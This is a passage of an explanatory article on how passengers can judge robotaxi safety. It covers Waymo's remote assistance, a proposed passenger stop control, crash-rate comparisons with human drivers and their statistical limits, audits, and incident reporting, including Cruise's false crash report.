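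Passengers cannot call Remote Assistance themselves. The car requests information from it, usually gets an answer within seconds, and then selects its next action. This works when the car detects that it needs help, but a car that is driving into a closed lane without detecting a problem will not send a request. Waymo's June changes gave remote staff more ability to help a car that had already entered a construction zone, which addresses part of this weakness if somebody notices in time.

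Senator Markey's office, in an investigation of remote assistance, criticises Waymo for employing some of these staff in the Philippines and argues that this brings safety, security and privacy risks. The distance alone adds little delay. A signal takes about 0.06 seconds to travel each way through 11,000 kilometres of optical fibre, so a car at 70 mph moves less than 4 metres during the round trip. A person takes far longer to understand the scene. Real connections are slower and sometimes fail, but this matters much less when staff only advise the cars than it would if they steered them. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* announces new standards for remote operations staff.

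Faster answers would not solve everything, because the person who answers may still not get the car under control. In 2021, a Waymo van carrying a passenger in Chandler, Arizona, stopped at a turn because cones had closed the lane it needed. Waymo sent roadside help, but the van set off again before help arrived and then stopped between two lanes, partly blocking traffic (Autoblog, 2021). A staff member talked to the passenger while the van made one poor choice after another. 4brad's *Waymo Peforms Embarrassingly In Construction Cone Situation* raises the possibility that the van was acting on wrong remote instructions that nobody corrected. Bryant Walker Smith, who studies automated vehicles, was surprised that nobody ordered the van to stay where it was, according to Stanford CIS's *Traffic cones confused a Waymo self-driving car. Then things got worse*. The service has changed a great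 deal since then.

Rider Support is better suited to helping passengers after an incident. When a representative reached Slade, the car had already pulled over. She asked whether he wanted to continue the journey, but he did not, and he took an Uber home. Agents can now arrange a replacement car when a trip is interrupted.

### Should passengers have a stop control?

One way to make a passenger like Slade less helpless would be a control that makes the car brake at once, without looking for a parking space. If he had pressed it five seconds after the car reached 70 mph, and the car had braked at a moderate 3 metres per second squared, it would have stopped after about 320 metres in total, roughly half of the 630. The car would also not have driven through the rest of the zone.

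The main difficulty is where the car stops. A driver who comes up behind a stationary car at 70 mph needs about 145 metres to stop, assuming two seconds to react and then hard braking. Around a bend or at night, that driver may not see the car in time. A car that stops in a closed lane shouldn't have normal traffic behind it, although trucks and workers may be there. 4brad made a similar point about the van in Chandler, which did less harm in the construction zone than when it blocked traffic. But the passenger who presses the button may not know whether the lane is closed.

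A badly placed stop can also harm people outside the car. Axios reports that during a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026, a Waymo that was trying to turn around stopped sideways across the road and blocked an ambulance. Passengers with a stop button could cause similar trouble by stopping the car on a railway crossing or in a junction. Some would press it as a joke, while drunk, or because they disliked a safe manoeuvre. Others might stop the car next to a hostile person they wanted to get away from.

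The balance depends on how often each of these happens. Suppose that over a million rides a stop control prevents 0.5 serious crashes and passengers press it 200 times without good reason. It improves safety only if

200 × q < 0.5

where q is the chance that an unnecessary stop causes a serious crash. So q must be below 0.25 percent. These inputs are invented, but operators could find out a good deal about the real ones from their records of when passengers use the existing button and what was happening on the road.

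A control with two stages would probably work better than a simple emergency brake. Pressing it once could slow the car, switch on the hazard lights and open a priority call to staff who can stop the car. Holding it down could stop the car in its lane. Halving the speed cuts the energy in a crash by three-quarters, and a slower car gives both the software and the staff more time to respond. The control should also be able to operate the brakes independently of the main driving software. Otherwise it would fail in the same situations as the button that passengers already have.

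The question is less urgent on freeways for now because Waymo has suspended its rides there. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that the company is still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, who can brake for themselves. City streets are also an easier place to introduce a stop control, because the same moderate braking stops a car from 30 mph (48 km/h) in about 30 metres, and drivers in town are used to the car in front stopping for no obvious reason.

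## What evidence can replace watching the driver

A stop control would help only passengers who noticed a failure in time, and most passengers probably wouldn't notice. A good reason to trust a robotaxi therefore has to come from evidence available before the ride, such as the fleet's crash record or the tests its software had to pass.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo has the largest record. Its safety data page covers 271.3 million driverless miles up to the end of June 2026 in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo counts its cars' crashes regardless of fault and estimates how many crashes average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

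| Outcome | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

The counts follow from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The intervals come from a simple calculation that assumes the human rate is known exactly, so they reflect only chance variation, not errors in the comparison.

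The outcome closest to a passenger's own risk is an airbag deploying in the Waymo car. That happened 0.05 times per million miles, compared with 1.06 times in human-driven vehicles.

To estimate the human rates, Waymo's researchers use police crash records and mileage for passenger vehicles in the same counties. They leave out freeways and give more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most. The choice of area matters because human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. The researchers also raise the human injury rate because an estimated 32 percent of injury crashes are not reported to the police. This adjustment favours Waymo, but without it the reduction would still be about 74 percent.

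The methods come from peer-reviewed papers by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, which Waymo lists among its own publications. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises two of them. Over 7.1 million miles, Waymo's cars had 80 percent fewer injury crashes and 55 percent fewer police-reported crashes than the human benchmarks. Over 56.7 million miles, the largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at intersections. Peer reviewers can judge the methods, and anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation, but neither would reveal a crash the company had failed to report.

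The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, made its own comparison of Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in July 2026. For *Rise of the machines*, its researchers read the crash descriptions operators had filed and judged which crashes a person would typically report to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes, according to Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026). TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rate as 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

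The estimated reduction is 68 percent, with a range of about 60 to 76 percent accounting only for chance. IIHS did the analysis independently of Waymo, but Waymo supplied both the crash reports and the mileage.

### Objections to the comparison

Hughes (2026) points out in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint* that crash data are much harder to sort through for automated vehicles than for human drivers. The IIHS researchers had to judge each description by hand and may have misjudged some, but the true number of Waymo crashes would have to be about three times the 64 they counted to erase the difference. The gap in mileage matters even less. The study covered about 50 million Waymo miles and 222 billion human miles, according to ConsumerAffairs (2026), but nearly all the uncertainty comes from the smaller Waymo sample. At the human rate, Waymo's cars would have had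 about 203 crashes over the same distance, and chance could not plausibly reduce that to 64.

Other critics argue that Waymo compares expensive new cars with a human-driven fleet that includes old cars and distracted drivers. According to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), they think the results mainly show how well automatic emergency braking works. A study of insurance claims by the insurer Swiss Re, in collaboration with Waymo, partly answers them. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92 percent fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers overall and 90 percent fewer than drivers of recent models with modern assistance systems, so newer cars explain little of the difference.

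Distracted, drunk and sleepy drivers are harder to remove from the comparison, because nobody knows how many miles people drive that way. To match Waymo's injury record, sober and attentive drivers would need a crash rate less than a fifth of the human average. A passenger would also want a comparison with taxi drivers, but Waymo says that public data on crashes and mileage do not allow one across a wide range of outcomes.

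Robotaxis also drive some of their miles empty, which probably lowers the injury count a little. Empty miles cannot explain the airbag results, because the airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board.

Philip Koopman raises the most important objection for silent failures. According to Infobae, he argues that combined safety figures can understate unusual cases and minor incidents. For example, a car that drives through a closed lane without hitting anything does not raise the crash rate. Waymo's low crash rate is therefore compatible with California's decision to bar it from freeways, and the comparison also excludes freeway driving.

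### How many miles without a death would be enough?

Waymo includes deaths in its "serious injury or worse" category but does not report them separately, because it has not driven far enough for a statistically meaningful comparison. The lack of a separate figure does not mean that its 271 million miles were free of deaths.

The distance needed is easy to estimate. If a fleet has r deaths per mile on average, the chance that it drives n miles without one is e^(−rn). The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that gives that record a 5 percent chance:

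e^(−rn) = 0.05, so r = −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

This is the 95 percent upper bound on the rate. To show that a fleet is no deadlier than human drivers, the bound must be no higher than the human rate. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* puts the US rate at 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles for the first half of 2026, so

n = 3 × 100 million / 1.02 ≈ 294 million miles

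The second half of the year is usually deadlier. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities And Fatality Rate* (2026) gives a full-year rate of 1.10 for 2025, which makes the answer about 273 million. Both rates are provisional.

A single death would raise the required distance from 294 million miles to about 465 million. Showing that a fleet is 80 percent less deadly than human drivers would take about 1.5 billion miles without a death. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have only a 5 percent chance of completing 294 million miles without a death, so failing to reach these distances would not show that a fleet is dangerous.

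The national rate is also an imperfect benchmark. It includes freeways and rural roads, and it counts each death in a two-vehicle crash against the miles of both vehicles, while a robotaxi company counts the death against only its own miles. If fatal crashes involved 1.5 vehicles on average (an assumed figure), the fairer human rate would be 1.53, and about 196 million miles would be enough.

### New software and new roads

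Waymo's cars have been driving about 50 million miles a quarter, so they take almost 18 months to drive 294 million. Their software changes during that time. Waymo combines the results of all its releases because each one has too few crashes to analyse separately. This is a reasonable way to measure the service's overall effect, but it doesn't measure the safety of the one release a passenger rides with.

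Suppose a new release has driven five million miles without a serious injury. The upper bound from those miles alone is 3/5, or 0.6 serious-injury crashes per million miles, almost three times the human rate of 0.21. The release would have to drive about 14 million miles without a serious injury to bring the bound down to the human rate, which would take roughly four weeks if the whole fleet used it.

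Miles driven on earlier software are still some evidence about a new release, since most of the software may be unchanged. How much they count depends on what changed. A release that brakes more gently for cyclists could make one rare kind of crash more likely without changing the rest of the driving, and data from hundreds of millions of earlier miles would not show the added risk.

CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) quotes the company's claim that its strong performance carried over to new settings, including Atlanta. The claim is well supported for injuries in general, because Waymo's cars had about 7 injury crashes in 8.6 million miles there, where human drivers would have had about 56. Waymo also lists a 100 percent reduction in serious injuries in Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about two serious-injury crashes over that distance. The upper bound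 on Waymo's rate of these crashes is 0.35 per million miles, above the human rate of 0.22, so its true rate could still be as high as the human one.

An average can also hide a dangerous type of road. Suppose a fleet drives 95 percent of its miles on city streets, at a fifth of the human crash rate, and 5 percent on freeways, at three times the human rate. If human drivers crash equally often on both, the fleet's overall rate is

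0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 3 = 0.34

times the human rate. The company could truthfully report 66 percent fewer crashes while its freeway passengers faced three times the usual risk. (These numbers are invented.) Passengers therefore need results for the kind of road they will travel on.

### Data on other operators

Waymo's results are not evidence that other companies' cars are safe, because those cars use different sensors and software and operate in different areas. IIHS states that its findings apply only to the driverless vehicles it studied.

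Of the crashes that operators had reported, IIHS judged that 50 involving Cruise vehicles, 10 involving Zoox vehicles and 10 involving other companies' vehicles were likely to be police-reportable. It could not turn these counts into rates because only Waymo's mileage was available, and the same count could be a good record or a poor one depending on the miles driven.

The Next Web reports that Zoox has driven three million miles, which is too few to show much about its safety. Even if those miles included no serious injuries, the upper bound on the serious-injury rate would be one per million miles, almost five times the human rate on the streets where Waymo drives.

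Tesla has reported 14 crashes of its Austin robotaxi service to NHTSA but often withholds the crash descriptions as confidential business information, according to auto motor und sport's *Waymo vs. Mensch*. When it does, researchers cannot judge for themselves how a crash happened.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the mix of crash types, which requires no mileage data, so it can cover every operator that reports crashes to NHTSA. But you cannot tell from the mix how safe a fleet is. In Waymo's data, rear-end injury crashes are 48 percent less frequent per mile than expected from human drivers. They still make up about 48 percent of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with 17 percent of those expected from human drivers, because other types fell even more. IIHS also found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91 percent less often than human drivers did, while other vehicles ran into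 them from behind only 40 percent less often. In most of the remaining rear-end crashes, then, another vehicle probably hit the Waymo.

These data all come from the United States and provide no evidence about Baidu's Apollo Go in China.

### Safety criteria and audits

Crash rates are available only after a fleet has exposed people to risk. To decide whether a release is ready, Waymo tests it against acceptance criteria for the vehicle, its driving behaviour and the company's operations. Waymo also prepares a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the remaining risk is not unreasonable.

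One test compares the software with a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the conflict develop. This is a stricter standard than the average driver and closer to what a passenger hopes to see in a taxi driver. In another study, Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and substituted its simulated car for each driver. The car avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the driver who had to respond.

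These results are encouraging, but the reconstructed crashes all happened to human drivers. Testing the software on them can show whether it avoids human mistakes, but is much less likely to expose mistakes that people seldom make, such as forgetting a police officer's signal once a passing vehicle hides the officer.

Waymo also sets the criteria and decides whether the software has met them. Outsiders could test this process if the company published a predicted crash rate before each major release and compared it with the actual rate afterwards. A run of accurate predictions would be a good reason to trust the next one, even for a city where the cars had not yet driven.

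Independent audits can check some of what companies claim. Waymo says an outside auditor found its Remote Assistance programme in line with industry best practice. The finding covers how staff advise the cars, but not how well the cars drive.

An audit of crash reporting would be especially useful. An auditor could take 300 random recordings in which a car's sensors detected an impact and check whether the company had reported each one that qualified. If none was missing, the 3/n rule would put the share of unreported impacts at no more than about 1 percent. The auditor would have to choose the recordings, because a company could leave out the embarrassing ones.

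### Incident reports and honest disclosure

Since 2021, NHTSA has required operators to report crashes involving their automated vehicles. According to Infobae, Waymo's cars were in 797 crashes over six months under this rule. The total includes minor crashes because operators must report any physical contact with another vehicle, a person or property. In 41 percent of Waymo's reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph.

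The reports are less useful than they could be, because companies must report crashes but generally not miles driven. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) calls for better federal monitoring. The institute's method of reading each crash description by hand will become impractical as fleets grow. NHTSA also removed the form's field for a crash's zip code in June 2025 and restored it that September, which left a gap in the data for anyone comparing neighbourhoods.

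The system also relies on operators to tell the truth. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, then owned by General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). Cruise left the dragging out of its report to NHTSA. California's DMV suspended the company's driverless permits that month. In a 2024 agreement with the US Justice Department, Cruise admitted to filing a false report and accepted a $500,000 fine.

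The omission concealed the part of the crash that mattered most for judging the software. Many drivers might also have hit a woman thrown in front of them, but a driver who knew she was under the car would not have moved. Anyone who read only Cruise's report would have blamed the first driver for the harm and learned nothing about a dangerous flaw in how the car pulled over.

Recalls are also evidence, since each one describes a defect in some detail. But counting them is a poor way to compare companies, because an operator with no recalls may have better software, drive fewer miles or disclose defects less readily.

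Regulators can act on incidents long before crash statistics could prove a problem, as the DMV did when it barred Waymo from California's freeways without waiting for an injury. Acting early protects passengers against some of the failures that crash rates miss. But it works only if the regulator learns of the incidents and can restrict the cars, so passengers have less reason to rely on it where reporting rules are weak.

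### Can an average replace watching?

A passenger cannot tell from a fleet's low crash rate whether the car they are in is failing now. Similarly, a taxi driver's licence shows that the driver once met a standard, perhaps decades ago, but not whether they slept well last night.

A taxi passenger can look at the driver as well, so it is worth asking how much that would have to achieve. Human drivers have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles in the areas where Waymo operates, and Waymo's cars have 0.67. If taxi drivers crashed as often as the average driver, passengers would have to prevent a share p of their crashes to make a taxi as safe, where

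3.77 × (1 − p) = 0.67, so p ≈ 0.82

The invented taxi example at the start gave 18 percent, and the Swedish observers' results reduced it to about 6 percent. Even the 82 percent favors the taxi too much, because the human crash rate already includes journeys on which a passenger prevented a crash by speaking up.

Taxi drivers differ widely, and a passenger who smells alcohol on one can refuse to get in. These figures leave out that advantage of observing the driver. Robotaxis running the same software differ much less from one another, so passengers gain less from inspecting each car, and the fleet's average is a better guide to any one of them. But the average is less reliable in an unusual situation, so a passenger who sees the car heading for deep water should believe what they see, however good the company's record is.

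### Do safety records change people's trust?

Waymo hopes that publishing its results will persuade sceptics, according to Infobae. It had already been publishing favourable comparisons for years when YouGov ran a poll in May, and only 7 percent of respondents considered a driverless car the safer ride. Many of them may never have seen a safety record, though, so the poll does not show that such records fail to persuade people.

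A randomised experiment could test whether seeing a fleet's record helps people calibrate their trust. Researchers could show one group a good record, a second group a different fleet's worse record, and a third group no record. Participants would then rate their trust and choose between a robotaxi and a taxi for a real trip. As with passenger displays, the records would improve calibration only if the worse one produced clearly lower ratings and fewer robotaxi trips.

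The researchers should also vary who presents the figures. People have good reason to discount a company's account of its own safety, especially after Cruise, and might give the same numbers more weight if they came from IIHS. If the source made no difference, independent checking would still make the figures more reliable but would do little to win people's trust.
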